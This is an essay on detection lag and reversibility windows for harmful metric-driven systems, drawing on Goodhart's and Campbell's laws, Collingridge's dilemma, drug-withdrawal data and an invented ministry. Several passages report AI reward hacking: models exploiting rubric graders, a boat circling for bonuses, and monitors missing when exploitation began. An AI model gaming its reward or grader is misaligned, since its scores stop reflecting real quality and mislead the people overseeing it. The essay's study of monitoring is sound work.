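# Detection Lag and the Reversibility Window in Deploying Optimized AI Systems

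## Metrics, proxies and the difficulty of correcting a technology late

Schools, hospitals, lenders and websites guide much of their work by numbers such as test scores, waiting times, credit scores and clicks. A metric-driven system is an institution or machine that someone steers toward improving a measured number. The number usually stands in for something harder to measure, such as learning or health, and may stop tracking it. The system may then keep scoring better while it does harm, and years can pass before anyone with the power to correct it accepts that this is happening. By then, some of the harm may be irreversible. AI systems are metric-driven too, because training adjusts them to score well on a measurable quantity. Companies also release them to very large numbers of people at once.

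### A call centre judged on call length

A call centre exists to solve callers' problems, but its phone system logs the length of each call, not whether the problem was solved. Call Centre Helper's *Do You Know the Hidden Cost of AHT?* points out that managers can time a conversation precisely but cannot measure trust or understanding the same way, so organizations drift toward what is easy to count. The usual measure is average handling time, which CX Central's *Why it's time to ditch the Average Handling Time Metric* defines as all talking, holding and wrapping-up time divided by the number of calls. Even small reductions can save money. In a sample project from the University of Michigan (2024), a contact centre expected to cut at least 12 seconds from each of 940,000 customer contacts and save $112,800, or about a cent per second.

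Average handling time is a proxy, a measured number that stands in for the result people want. It becomes a target when managers tell staff to get the average below, say, six minutes. Optimization is the repeated adjustment of behaviour to improve the number. At first this may be entirely beneficial, since agents learn shortcuts and calls end sooner. Once the easy savings are gone, the remaining ways to shorten a call include some that leave the caller's problem unsolved. CX Central lists agents who hang up on callers as the target time approaches and agents who pass difficult calls to another department. *Expert's Angle*, a column from the call-centre trade body ICMI, describes much the same behaviour.

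These are practitioners' reports, not controlled comparisons, but an invented example shows why the problem would not show up in average handling time. Suppose a billing error takes eight minutes to settle. A hurried agent ends the call after five, and the customer rings back for another five. Average handling time has fallen from eight minutes to five, but the total time spent on the error has risen from eight to ten. The manager sees an improvement, even though the customer has queued twice and the company has paid for two extra minutes.

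Repeat calls are common. ICMI cites a 2008 study by the SQM Group in which the average centre solved only 68 percent of problems on the first call. Nobody can tell from that figure how much of the other 32 percent comes from time targets. To find out, a manager would need an audit measure, which is a separate measure of the intended result that isn't tied to any reward. For example, the centre could phone a random sample of callers a week later and ask whether the problem had gone away, as long as no one's bonus depended on the answers.

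### Goodhart's law and Campbell's law

The best-known statement of the general problem, Goodhart's law, comes from central banking. In the early 1970s central banks began to set targets for the money supply, because past data showed that it had a fairly stable relationship with people's incomes in current prices, and so with inflation. Britain adopted a new approach to monetary management in 1971. Charles Goodhart, an economist at the Bank of England, described the experience of operating it as "troublesome and at times unhappy" in *Problems of Monetary Management* (1984). In his encyclopedia entry *Goodhart's law* (2018), he recalls that by 1975 the old relationships had broken down in many countries, and that the breakdown seemed worst for whichever measure of money each country had chosen to target.

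The most important detail is that the relationship for the chosen measure weakened most. The oil shock and the other upheavals of 1973 and 1974 could have weakened every such relationship, but they do not readily explain this difference. In Britain, banks had started to compete for deposits by offering better interest rates. This increased the broad measure of money, which the Bank of England preferred as its guide, while the relationship for a narrower measure held steady.

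At a conference in Sydney in 1975, Goodhart said that an observed statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for ...". He meant it as a "humorous, throwaway line", based on limited observation and no deeper analysis. Most people now quote the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's version, from a 1997 article on audit in British universities: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." McIntyre (2000) notes that she was following an earlier essay by Keith Hoskin on accountability. Strathern's wording is catchier than Goodhart's but makes a stronger claim. He described a tendency in the relationship between economic quantities, and plenty of targets do some good. *On the strength of goodhart's law* (Majka, Bouaziz and El-Mhamdi) describes recent attempts in machine learning to distinguish cases where optimizing a proxy serves the intended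 goal from cases where it damages that goal.

The American psychologist Donald Campbell came to a similar view by studying social programmes. In *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change*, Campbell (1976) wrote that the more people use a quantitative social indicator to make decisions, "the more subject it will be to corruption pressures", and the more likely it becomes to "distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor". He presented a version of the paper in Hungary in May 1974 and published it in December 1976.

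Those are two separate kinds of damage, and one of Campbell's examples contains both. Officials in some American jurisdictions judged the police by their clearance rate, the share of crimes they solved. Drawing on research by Jerome Skolnick, Campbell described officers who made the rate inaccurate by leaving complaints unrecorded, or by recording them only after solving them. The pressure to raise the rate also distorted justice through plea bargains. A burglar caught in the act could get a lighter sentence by confessing to a stack of unsolved burglaries, since each confession improved the clearance rate, and Skolnick believed that many of these men were confessing to crimes they had not committed.

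Goodhart was mainly concerned with losing a useful guide, and a central bank that loses one can look for another. Campbell's second kind of damage is harder to repair, because a false confession remains after the police department changes its statistics. Campbell acknowledged that his evidence was "predominantly anecdotal". It shows that targets have corrupted police work, employment offices and Soviet factories, but not how often this happens.

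Campbell also offered an explanation for why some numbers stay accurate. In Chicago, vote counts had elaborate safeguards and the census had very few, yet people trusted the census and distrusted the vote counts. Campbell thought they were right. Votes had always brought jobs, money and power, but until recently hardly anyone had used the census for political decisions, so hardly anyone had a reason to tamper with it. The same reasoning supports checking a metric against an audit measure that people have little reason to distort. If the audit measure becomes important enough to affect budgets, however, it will come under the same pressure as the metric it was supposed to check.

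According to Goodhart's encyclopedia entry, authorities that have set a target often want to show that they have met it. They may change their own behaviour to do so, or ignore manipulation when they notice it. The people best placed to discover that a target is failing then have a reason not to, so a harm can go unrecognized for longer. Neither Goodhart nor Campbell, however, gave a time scale for any of this. A regularity might collapse in a month or in a decade, and the collapse might be obvious or almost invisible.

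### How a trained AI system is metric-driven

Thomas (2019) wrote in *The problem with metrics is a big problem for AI* that "at their heart, what most current AI approaches do is to optimize metrics." This is almost literally true. A model is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers, often billions of them. During training, a program repeatedly runs the model on data, scores its outputs, and adjusts the numbers slightly to improve the score.

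The score measures different things in different systems. A website's ranking model predicts which items a person will click, and the site shows the likeliest ones first, using clicks as a proxy for what the person would value seeing. A credit-scoring model uses past borrowers' records to predict who will fail to repay. Repayment matters directly to the lender, but it is only a rough proxy for what borrowers or regulators might want from a credit system. With a chatbot, people rate or compare its answers, a second model learns to predict their ratings, and further training pushes the chatbot toward answers that the second model rates highly. This training uses approval as a proxy for accuracy and usefulness, but a rater in a hurry may well approve of a pleasant answer that is wrong.

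Researchers have many examples of AI systems that learned to score highly without doing the intended task. TDWI (2026), a publisher for data professionals, describes a simulated racing boat that circled to collect bonuses and never finished the race. Anyone who watches the boat for a minute can see the failure. Detection lag matters for systems such as those that rank pages or decide on loans, because each decision looks reasonable by itself and any harm shows up only across many people and over time.

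The comparison with institutions is limited because people game a target knowingly. A call centre agent who cuts off a caller knows that the problem is unsolved, and some people in that position will object, confess, or talk to a journalist. Training adjusts a model toward a metric, but nothing in the procedure requires the model to represent the intended result, let alone recognize that it is missing it. AI systems are therefore likely to provide less early warning from within than institutions get from uneasy insiders. The evidence has to come from audit measures, from the engineers and staff who work with the model, or from the people affected by it.

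The people being scored may also game the model. *Goodhart's Law and Machine Learning* (Hennessy and Goodhart, 2023) analyzes what happens when a statistician fits a scoring formula to honest historical records, then applies it to people who know the formula and can alter their own data at a cost. Suppose an input has weight β, and shifting it by an amount a costs a person ½ca², where c determines how quickly the cost rises. The shift adds βa to the person's score, so the best choice is a = β/c, which inflates the score by β²/c. With a weight of 2 and a cost parameter of 4, people shift the input by half a unit and gain one point, at a cost equivalent to half a point. People gain more from manipulating an input when its weight is larger.

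In this simple version, everyone inflates their score by the same amount, so the statistician can make the predictions as good as before by subtracting that amount from every score. People still spend effort manipulating their data, because anyone who stopped would score lower. But the correction depends on knowing in advance how much effort manipulation takes. A statistician who doesn't know this has to wait for outcomes to reveal the error, and the uncorrected formula stays in use in the meantime.

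### Collingridge's dilemma and his remedy

Waiting for outcomes is also dangerous, as David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, explained in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). People can easily change a technology early in its life, he argued, but they know too little about its harmful effects at that stage to justify doing so. *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (Croy, 1996) quotes his statement that "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow".

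Collingridge's example was the motor car. In 1908 its design and use would have been easy to change, but nobody could have foreseen how it would pollute the air. By the time everyone could see the pollution, other technologies had come to depend on the car, a condition Collingridge called entrenchment, and changing the car meant changing them too.

Collingridge thought that better forecasting would not solve the problem, and proposed that people instead favor decisions that are easy to correct. He called a decision highly "corrigible" when people can discover a mistake quickly and cheaply, when the mistake does little damage in the meantime, and when they can remove that damage quickly and cheaply. In *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, Genus and Stirling collect the practical advice that follows from this. It includes keeping several technical options available, so that nobody has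 to rely on one, and choosing options with low fixed costs when the cost of a future remedy is unknown, because less money is lost if the choice proves wrong. It also includes preferring many small units to a few large ones, and avoiding long lead times and specialized infrastructure. Collingridge tested these ideas on system-built tower blocks, nuclear power, large irrigation schemes and the American space shuttle, all of which had the features he warned against.

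Collingridge accepted that flexibility is usually expensive. Small units give up economies of scale, and monitoring costs money even when it finds nothing. He also saw partly social obstacles: competition narrows the range of options that anyone seriously considers, and experts and organizations with a stake in a technology deflect criticism of it. Genus and Stirling fault him for not settling how the people a technology affects are to gain real influence over decisions about it. This matters here because a harm can be detected and still go uncorrected until someone who can act on it learns of it.

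Croy objected that if nobody in 1908 could foresee air pollution from cars, then nobody could have estimated the cost of the damage or of the monitoring needed to detect it. A developer who cannot estimate those costs cannot tell which path is the most corrigible or how much to spend on staying flexible, and the mistakes may turn out to be trivial. Collingridge answered that people can judge flexibility from the system itself, by how quickly and cheaply its controller can change it, without knowing what conditions it will face. Croy replied that this does not justify the expense, since flexibility is worth paying for only if there is some forecast of serious mistakes. He recommended the more modest rule of always including some easily corrected options among the alternatives under development.

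Croy has the stronger argument about cases of total ignorance, but institutions that deploy metric-driven systems know more than that. Although nobody can list in advance everything that a new ranking model or test target will do, Goodhart and Campbell identified one place to look, the gap between the proxy and the desired result. Before deploying a system, an institution can estimate the cost of monitoring that gap. It can also ask, for a call centre target as much as for a chatbot, what evidence independent of the score would show that the score no longer means what it used to.

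The value of monitoring a deployed system depends on whether it reveals harm early enough to correct it. Collingridge's dilemma is that knowledge of a technology's harms tends to grow after deployment while correction tends to get harder, but it doesn't specify how quickly either happens. For any particular system, the outcome depends on two durations. The detection lag runs from deployment until someone with the power to correct the system accepts that it is doing harm. It includes the wait for a first credible warning and the wait for someone in charge to believe it. The reversibility window is the time from deployment during which people could still undo a stated share of the harm with acceptable effort and expense, which may take much more than switching the system off. School test targets, hospital waiting-time targets, credit scoring and recommender ranking have all been in use long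 enough to leave a record of both durations, which can show whether the harm was recognized while it could still be undone.

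## Detection lag: how long a harm goes unrecognized

### Four dates

Four dates matter in the history of a harmful system. Deployment is the day the system starts to affect people. The first warning is the first credible, datable report that it is doing harm. Recognition, which ends the detection lag, comes when someone who can correct the system accepts that the harm is real. Effective correction comes when a change starts to reduce the harm, often well after someone announces the change. The time from recognition to effective correction is the response time.

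Economists have long split delays in a similar way. In 1948 Milton Friedman divided the time a government takes to counter a slump into three parts: from the need for action to its recognition, from recognition to action, and from action to its effects. He suspected that quick actions tend to have slow effects. A central bank can buy bonds promptly, but the economy responds slowly, while new public spending is slow to start but creates jobs almost at once. This difference would be lost in a single figure for the whole delay. The response time covers Friedman's last two parts, because the harm continues through both.

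Friedman measured the lag from when the need for action arose. The detection lag starts at deployment, so it also includes any time before the harm appears. If a system works well for two years, then turns harmful, and people recognize the harm five years after deployment, the detection lag is five years, even though there was no harm to detect in the first two. Deployment is still the more practical starting point because its date is known, whereas people usually have to work out afterwards when a harm began, and may not be able to. But anyone judging how well a monitoring scheme worked should subtract the time before the harm began, since no monitoring could have shortened it.

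### The lag depends on who has to know

In an invented example, a ministry gives its employment offices a program that matches jobseekers to vacancies. The ministry judges each office by the share of jobseekers placed in a job within 30 days, and it keeps tuning the program to raise that share. After two good years, more and more of the quick placements are in jobs that soon end.

| Months after deployment | Event |
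|---|---|
| 0 | All offices start using the program |
| 24 | Jobseekers begin to fare worse than they did before deployment |
| 33 | Caseworkers notice the same people coming back |
| 62 | University researchers publish a study based on tax records |
| 68 | A newspaper reports the study |
| 77 | The minister accepts the finding |
| 84 | A new target takes effect |

The caseworkers knew about the harm after 33 months, the researchers after 62, the newspaper's readers after 68 and the minister after 77. The detection lag is 77 months, because only the minister can change a national target. The response took another seven months. No harm occurred in 24 of the 77 months, which leaves 53 in which somebody could have found the problem.

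The caseworkers knew about the harm 44 months before the minister accepted it, so for most of the lag the information existed but did not reach the people above them. This ministry would probably gain more from listening to its caseworkers than from collecting better statistics.

The date of the first warning depends on what people wrote down. If the caseworkers only complain to one another, the first credible report on record is the researchers' study at month 62. If one of them emails her manager at month 33 and a historian later finds the email, the first warning dates from month 33 instead. The measured wait for a warning is then 29 months shorter, and the wait for someone to believe it is 29 months longer, so the total is still 77 months.

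Recognition is harder to date, because officials can believe something privately long before they admit it. In practice the date has to come from a document, such as a speech or a revised rule, so recorded lags are probably somewhat too long.

### Why pressure on a metric delays recognition

Any large organization would take some time to recognize a harm. Pressure on a metric adds to the delay, most directly because the organization often relies on the same metric to detect harm. The ministry tracks 30-day placements because they are its best regular information on how well the offices work. Once it rewards offices for raising that number, the number can rise whether or not people are finding lasting work. Neal (2013), in *The Consequences of Using One Assessment System to Pursue Two Objectives*, describes the same problem in education, where officials often use one set of tests to measure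 pupils and judge their teachers. Teachers respond by coaching pupils in test technique, which often distorts both measurements. Neal concludes that separate assessments would probably be more accurate for both purposes.

A rising score also makes people who complain less credible. By month 62, the researchers have one study to set against the minister's five years of record figures. Pressure on the metric can therefore lengthen both halves of the detection lag, first by delaying the first warning and then by giving officials a reason to doubt it.

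The harm also tends to affect results that nobody measures. A caseworker has a fixed number of hours, so more time spent on quick placements leaves less for other work, perhaps training or the search for a job that suits the person. If the ministry has no figures on how well jobs suit people, it can search its data thoroughly and find nothing wrong.

Often the people being judged also supply the data. Campbell's police officers kept their clearance rate high by leaving complaints unrecorded. In medicine, *Delays in the post-marketing withdrawal of drugs* (Onakpoya, Heneghan and Aronson, 2015) mentions eight deaths from the drug dithiazanine iodide. Medical publications covered only two, and the other six appeared in a drug company's brochure. Outsiders who report harm can suffer for it. *Consequences to patients, clinicians, and manufacturers*, a study of very serious drug reactions, documents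 repercussions for 11 clinicians who had reported them. The articles describing the reactions appeared a median of 7.5 years after the drugs were approved.

Scores are usually available sooner than outcomes. A job-placement office knows within 30 days whether it has placed someone, but it takes a year to learn whether that person has kept a job for a year. The outcome may also have many other causes. *How safe are new drugs?* (Lexchin, 2014) lists the dates drugs entered and left the Canadian market. Remoxipride, an antipsychotic, was withdrawn after 231 days over aplastic anaemia, a rare failure of the bone marrow. Synthetic salmon calcitonin was withdrawn over cancer after 7,750 days, more than 21 years. Calcitonin probably lasted longer partly because cancer develops slowly and is common even without the drug, so a few extra cases don't stand out.

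A comparison group remedies that problem, but an organization gives it up when it deploys a system everywhere at once. The heart drug flecainide suppresses extra heartbeats, which a doctor can count on a recording. According to *Wide Spectrum of Flecainide Toxicity*, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved it in 1985 for a dangerous type of fast heartbeat, although safety data had already linked it to new rhythm disturbances. In 1987 researchers began a trial to test whether suppressing extra heartbeats would prevent sudden death in people who had recently had a heart attack. They gave 755 patients flecainide or a similar drug, encainide, and 743 a placebo. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* reports that after an average of ten months, the risk of death was 2.5 times higher on the drugs, and the researchers stopped the trial early.

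The drugs suppressed the extra heartbeats, so by the measure doctors could see, the treatment was working. A doctor without a placebo group would have noticed some deaths among patients with damaged hearts, who were at risk of dying anyway. The result applies to that high-risk group, not to everyone with heart disease, but finding it took a controlled comparison. A ministry that switches every office to a new program on the same day can only compare outcomes before and after the switch. If the economy changes in the meantime, the ministry cannot easily tell whether the program or the economy affected the jobseekers.

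### What an audit measure would have shown

Suppose that before deployment the employment offices placed 400 of every 1,000 jobseekers within 30 days, and that 65 percent of those, or 260 people, were in work a year after registering. Of the other 600, 40 percent, or 240 people, were in work by then, so the offices had the result they wanted for 500 of every 1,000 jobseekers. After deployment the offices place more people within 30 days, but a shrinking share of those placements lasts. The rate for everyone else stays at 40 percent.

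The ministry's audit measure is a telephone survey: a year after people register, interviewers ask a random sample whether they are in work.

| Year of registration | Placed within 30 days, per 1,000 | Share of those in work a year later | All in work a year later, per 1,000 | Month in which the audit is complete |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before deployment | 400 | 65% | 500 | 12 |
| Year 1 | 500 | 64% | 520 | 24 |
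| Year 2 | 550 | 60% | 510 | 36 |
| Year 3 | 600 | 50% | 460 | 48 |
| Year 4 | 650 | 40% | 400 | 60 |

The score rises every year. By year 4, the offices place 250 more people in every 1,000 quickly than they did before deployment, but the number of quick placements that lead to work a year later is unchanged at 260. The number of other jobseekers in work has fallen from 240 to 140 because there are fewer of them. In total, 100 fewer people in every 1,000 are in work.

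The program did help at first, so an evaluation of its first year would have correctly reported an improvement. AI training often follows the same course. According to *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), high scores early in training tend to go with real quality, but strong optimization pushes a model toward unusual outputs whose quality the score measures poorly. A good early result is therefore weak evidence about what further optimization will do.

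The audit result first falls below the old level among people who registered in year 3, whom the interviewers finish calling at month 48. This drop of four percentage points is just large enough to distinguish from chance if the audit samples 2,000 people a year. If it samples only 400, the ministry has to wait for the ten-point drop at month 60. Both dates are well before month 77, when the minister accepted the problem in the original timeline, though the minister would still have to believe the audit's warning.

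The ministry could save time by calling people after three months, which would give it the year 3 figures by month 39. But having a job after three months is only a proxy for lasting work, so the ministry would still need to run the slower survey occasionally to check that the two were still correlated.

### A training score that kept rising

Researchers who train AI models can run an audit measure from the first step, which ministries rarely do. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model to answer medical and science questions. Each question had a rubric, a weighted list of criteria for a good answer. A second, cheaper model, GPT-4o-mini, decided which criteria an answer met, and training adjusted the first model to meet more of them. Every 25 training steps, three stronger models from different companies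 audited the first model by applying the same rubrics to its answers to 300 test questions in each subject. Their verdicts never influenced the training.

The training score rose sharply in both medicine and science, while the auditors' score improved much less and then levelled off. At each check, Mahmoud and colleagues took the criteria for which the model had just started to earn credit and calculated how much of that credit all three auditors rejected. During training, this share rose from 39 to 65 percent in medicine and from 63 to 75 percent in science. On HealthBench, a separate test of medical answers, the model peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. The training score peaked at or very near the end of every run, so an engineer watching only that score would have had no reason to stop.

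Replacing GPT-4o-mini with a stronger grader helped, and the rejected share in medicine stayed between 15 and 21 percent and did not grow. But the researchers also found a problem that no grader could fix. Using the rubric, the three auditors preferred the newly trained medical model's answers to the original model's on 85.8 percent of questions. Without the rubric, they preferred the original model's answers on 78.4 percent. The trained model's answers were more complete but less accurate, less relevant, and much more long-winded. About 90 percent of the rubrics' weight rewarded answers for containing something, and less than 9 percent penalized mistakes or unwanted material.

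If the auditors had only applied the rubric more strictly, they would have approved a model that they themselves considered worse. An audit measure therefore has to be independent of the metric's definition, as well as of the people or programs that calculate it. The ministry could confirm from every office's records that each 30-day placement was genuine and still learn nothing about the harm. The experiment is limited because the auditors are AI models that may share blind spots with the model they assess, and because the researchers had the resources for only one training run per setup.

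The time between audits also sets a minimum for the lag. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) audited their model every 20 training steps, using a grader that cost 20 times as much as the one used in training. On medical questions, the audit score peaked at 31.2 percent around step 240 and then declined, while the training grader's score for the same test answers kept rising to 72 percent. On science questions, the audit score fell by more than 20 points from its peak. A team that audited only at step 600 to save money would have seen one low score, with no sign that the model had been better earlier.

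Neither experiment shows exactly when the model began to exploit its grader. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, came closer by giving the grader a known bias, such as a bonus for self-praise in answers, and tracking when the model started to exploit it. The bias was present from the first step, but exploitation began between steps 68 and 478 in six runs and never appeared in two others. These figures measure the delay before the harm begins, which is separate from the delay in noticing it.

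Wang and colleagues tested whether monitoring programs could find the starting point from the model's outputs and scores. The best monitor compared early outputs with late ones and missed the starting point by 20 steps on average. Two simpler monitors that looked at each step separately raised no alarm in three of the six runs. Each answer may look fine by itself, with the change visible only when someone compares answers from different times.

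### How long it takes to withdraw a harmful drug

Training steps cannot be converted into years of institutional delay. Medicine has unusually good records of such delays because drugs have launch dates, doctors publish suspected side effects, and withdrawals leave official documents. Onakpoya, Heneghan and Aronson (2016), in *Post-marketing withdrawal of 462 medicinal products because of adverse drug reactions*, searched regulators' websites, World Health Organization lists, medical databases and textbooks for prescription drugs withdrawn because of side effects. They found 462 and looked up the year each drug was launched, the year of the first published report of the side effect, and the year any country first withdrew the drug.

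| Interval | Median, all 462 drugs | Median, drugs launched after 1960 |
|---|---|---|
| Launch to first report | 8 years | 4 years |
| First report to first withdrawal | 6 years | 3 years |
| Launch to first withdrawal | 18 years | 10 years |

The first two rows don't add up to the third because each figure is a separate median, and some drugs took far longer than the typical one. Among drugs launched after 1960, a quarter took 19 years or more to reach their first withdrawal.

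Of the four dates, launch corresponds to deployment, the first report to the first warning, and withdrawal to the correction, at least in the first country to act. The review gives no date for the fourth, recognition. But if regulators or manufacturers accepted each problem between the first report and the withdrawal, the median detection lag for drugs launched after 1960 must be between four and ten years. It could be shorter if manufacturers often knew of a problem before anyone published it.

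Lexchin's Canadian data include the date of the regulator's first serious safety warning, which roughly marks when the harm was recognized. Of 22 drugs that Canada approved between 1990 and 2009 and later withdrew, 11 received such a warning before withdrawal. The warning came a median of 907 days after approval, and withdrawal came a median of 329 days after the warning. The time between warning and withdrawal was 23 days for cerivastatin, a cholesterol drug, and more than eight years for sibutramine, a weight-loss drug.

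Onakpoya and colleagues found that doctors' first reports of harm came sooner after launch for more recent drugs, but among drugs launched after 1960, the time from first report to withdrawal did not consistently improve. The drugs with the quickest first reports were not withdrawn any faster once harm was reported. From 1985 onwards, more than 80 percent of withdrawals came within five years of the first report, against just over half in the whole sample. But in the group's earlier review of drugs withdrawn over deaths, 47 percent of those launched after 1950 stayed on sale for more than two years after the first reported death.

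Part of the delay may come from the difficulty of proving that a drug caused the harm. In 71 percent of the 462 drug withdrawals studied, the best evidence available was case reports, which describe individual patients and have no comparison group. Regulators who act on such reports risk taking a useful drug away from people who need it, so some of the delay may be reasonable caution. A faster first warning is of limited use unless someone follows it up with a proper study.

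The trend toward quicker reports may also be partly an illusion. *Estimating a time-to-event distribution from right-truncated data in an epidemic* explains the problem using deaths from COVID-19. In a sample of people who had died by 5 April 2020, anyone who fell ill on 31 March must have died within about five days, so the most recent cases look the fastest even if the disease hasn't changed. Similarly, a review that ended in 2014 could include a drug launched in 2004 only if its harm was discovered and a country withdrew it within about ten years. The same bias should make regulators look quicker to act in recent years, so the lack of consistent improvement there is more convincing.

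A more serious limitation is that a sample of withdrawn drugs includes only harms that somebody recognized and considered bad enough for withdrawal. It leaves out the drugs that stayed on sale, so it cannot show how common harmful drugs are. *Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics* (Downing, Shah and colleagues, 2017) avoided this by starting with all 222 new drugs that the FDA approved from 2001 to 2010. Over a median of 11.7 years, 32 percent of them had at least one new safety problem serious enough for official action, and the first came a median of 4.2 years after approval. Only three of the 123 official actions were withdrawals, and the rest were new warnings. A newer study, *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval*, covers 52 cancer drugs that the FDA approved early, on less evidence than usual. It found later safety actions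 for 69 percent of them, after a median of 2.2 years, and only two safety withdrawals.

Some harmful drugs also leave the market without an official finding of harm. Bindel and Seifert (2026), in *US postmarketed drug removals*, counted 166 drugs that had left the US market. Manufacturers had discontinued 88 of them without an FDA ban, often for commercial reasons and sometimes partly for safety, but they often gave no exact reason. Onakpoya and colleagues excluded drugs with documented evidence of a purely commercial withdrawal, so they could have missed a harmful drug that its maker withdrew without citing safety.

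Even a study that starts with every approved drug cannot measure the lag for a harm that nobody has recognized yet, and leaving out such harms makes the typical lag look shorter than it is. The history of metric-driven systems has the same bias. School tests, waiting-time targets, credit scores and recommender systems became case studies because somebody noticed a problem and wrote about it. Their detection lags are therefore more likely to understate than overstate how long such harms usually go unrecognized.

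## Reversibility window: how long a harm can still be undone

A ten-year detection lag may do little lasting damage if people can still undo the harm afterward, but even a one-week lag is too long if the harm becomes permanent within days. The reversibility window is harder to date than the detection lag, partly because "reversible" has several meanings, and a system can stay reversible in one sense long after it has become irreversible in another.

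### Four meanings of "reversible"

A system's operation is often the easiest thing to reverse, because someone can switch it off. An organization can do this easily only while it has something to go back to. In *The Fall of an Algorithm*, Johnson, Andalibi and colleagues (2024) studied campaigns to make organizations give up harmful algorithms, and found that stand-alone products such as chatbots were much easier to abandon than algorithms that automate a bureaucracy's decisions. In May 2023, two days after an activist posted screenshots of the chatbot Tessa giving weight-loss advice, the US National Eating Disorders Association announced that it would shut Tessa down. When a court stopped Arkansas from using an algorithm to set disabled people's hours of home care, officials had to scramble for another way to set them.

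"Reversible" can also mean that an organization can redo the decisions it made with the system. To do so, it needs records of those decisions and a sound basis for making them again. An employer cannot reconsider rejected applications it has deleted, and even if it kept them, the jobs may already be filled.

Correcting a decision may not fully restore the people it harmed, because the correction may come after the damage has spread. Someone wrongly refused a training place can take it up three years later, but has still lost three years of better pay. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (2026) argues that such decisions also harm people by closing off futures, since a person steered down one path may stop seeing the others as possible. The remedies it proposes include second chances and help for people returning to a path that an earlier recommendation steered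 them away from.

Finally, people may want to restore the surrounding skills, habits and institutions. Shortly before Tessa's shutdown, the association had dismissed its helpline staff and planned to direct people to the chatbot instead. It could take Tessa down with an announcement, but rebuilding the helpline would mean hiring and training people. *AI Debris* (2026), an analysis of what failed AI systems leave behind, says that staff may also keep using a withdrawn system's categories and thresholds as informal "best practices". This is an example of persistence, in which an effect continues after its cause has been switched off. The habits of people who used a recommendation feed can persist in the same way.

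### Defining the window and the margin

Let H(t) be the harm that a system has done by time t after deployment. Let U(t) be the part of that harm that people could still undo, at a stated cost, if an effective correction began at time t. The share that is still reversible is

R(t) = U(t) / H(t).

The reversibility window, W, ends when R(t) first falls below a stated threshold, θ. If D is the detection lag and T is the response time, the margin is

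M = W − D − T.

If the margin is negative, the correction comes too late to undo the stated share of the harm.

Each person harmed also has a window, which opens on the day the harm reaches them. Suppose a system starts to do harm s months after deployment and harms the same number of people every month, and each person can recover for w months after being harmed. Once the harm has gone on for longer than w months, only the people harmed in the last w months can still recover. The share of harmed people who can still recover t months after deployment is then R(t) = w / (t − s). This share falls to the threshold θ at W = s + w/θ, which is the window for the whole system.

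The invented employment ministry's job-matching program began to harm jobseekers at month 24. The minister accepted the problem at month 77, and a new target took effect at month 84. Suppose the program harms 100 people a month, and retraining can fully restore anyone who starts it within 18 months. To be able to undo at least half of the harm, the ministry has a window of 24 + 18/0.5 = 60 months. If the ministry had run its telephone audit, and the minister had accepted the first bad result at month 48 and taken the same seven months to respond, the new target would have taken effect at month 55, within the window.

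| | With the audit | Without the audit |
|---|---|---|
| Correction takes effect | Month 55 | Month 84 |
| Margin | 60 − 48 − 7 = +5 months | 60 − 77 − 7 = −24 months |
| People harmed so far | 3,100 | 6,000 |
| People who can still be restored | 1,800 | 1,800 |
| People past restoring | 1,300 | 4,200 |
| R(t) | 58% | 30% |

Even with a positive margin, 1,300 people can no longer recover. The window for the whole system is 60 months, but the first people harmed could no longer recover from month 42. The number who can still recover is the same in both columns because it depends only on how many people the program harmed in the previous 18 months. The extra delay adds 2,900 people to the number who can no longer recover.

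The result also depends on the threshold. If the ministry wanted to be able to undo 80 percent of the harm, the window would close at month 46.5, and even the audit would come too late. Organizations should commit to a threshold before deployment, because if they chose it afterwards, they could pick one that made their response look prompt.

R(t), the share of harmed people who can still recover, can mislead even with a fixed threshold. If a system starts to harm people faster, recent victims make up a larger share of the total, and R(t) can rise even as the number of people who can no longer recover grows. Anyone reporting R(t) should therefore also report that number.

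Nobody can draw this curve in advance for a harm nobody has imagined, which was Croy's objection to Collingridge. Once someone has imagined the harm, they can often work from known dates, such as the start of a university term, an appeal deadline, or the day an office deletes its records.

### Undoing a harm and compensating for it

*Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (2026) distinguishes restitution, which restores the earlier state or reverses the decision, from compensation, which gives people money or other material help. It lists withdrawal of the system as a separate outcome. R(t) should count only restitution, because if it also counted compensation, any organization with enough money could claim that its window never closes.

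The same payment can undo a harm or only compensate for it, depending on what a person lost. *AI Debris* recounts that a parliamentary inquiry into the Dutch childcare benefits scandal found that officials had wrongly accused about 26,000 families of fraud and had often made them repay tens of thousands of euros. Many families fell into debt, and in more than 1,600 instances youth-protection services removed children from their homes. The government paid wrongly accused families €30,000 each, according to Johnson and colleagues. This roughly undid the harm for a family that had lost about that much and suffered no further consequences. Families who had spent years apart may have badly needed the money, but it only compensated them for the lost time.

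### Forty campaigns against harmful algorithms

Johnson and colleagues used incident databases and expert advice to choose 40 campaigns against algorithms used in hiring, policing, health care, education and other fields, and built a timeline of each from public documents. Organizations had abandoned 24 of the algorithms, and the other 16 were still in use. Organizations that abandoned an algorithm after deploying it usually did not reconsider the decisions they had already made with it. As far as the researchers knew, for example, employers did not look again at the resumes that a hiring algorithm had rejected. Most of the algorithms' owners paid no money to the people harmed, and none made amends for psychological or other non-material harm.

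The 24 abandonments don't give a success rate, because the researchers chose varied, well-documented cases and counted an algorithm as abandoned if at least one of its users had dropped it. For example, several US cities stopped using PredPol, which predicts where crime will happen, while dozens of others kept their contracts. *What Comes After Harm?* (2025) looked at a much broader sample of 1,060 AI incidents and found that only 47, or 4.4 percent, led to the lasting discontinuation of a product, feature or dataset. Many of the other incidents may not have called for anything so drastic. Still, the two studies suggest that organizations seldom use even the simplest kind of reversal, and that when they do, they usually leave past decisions in place.

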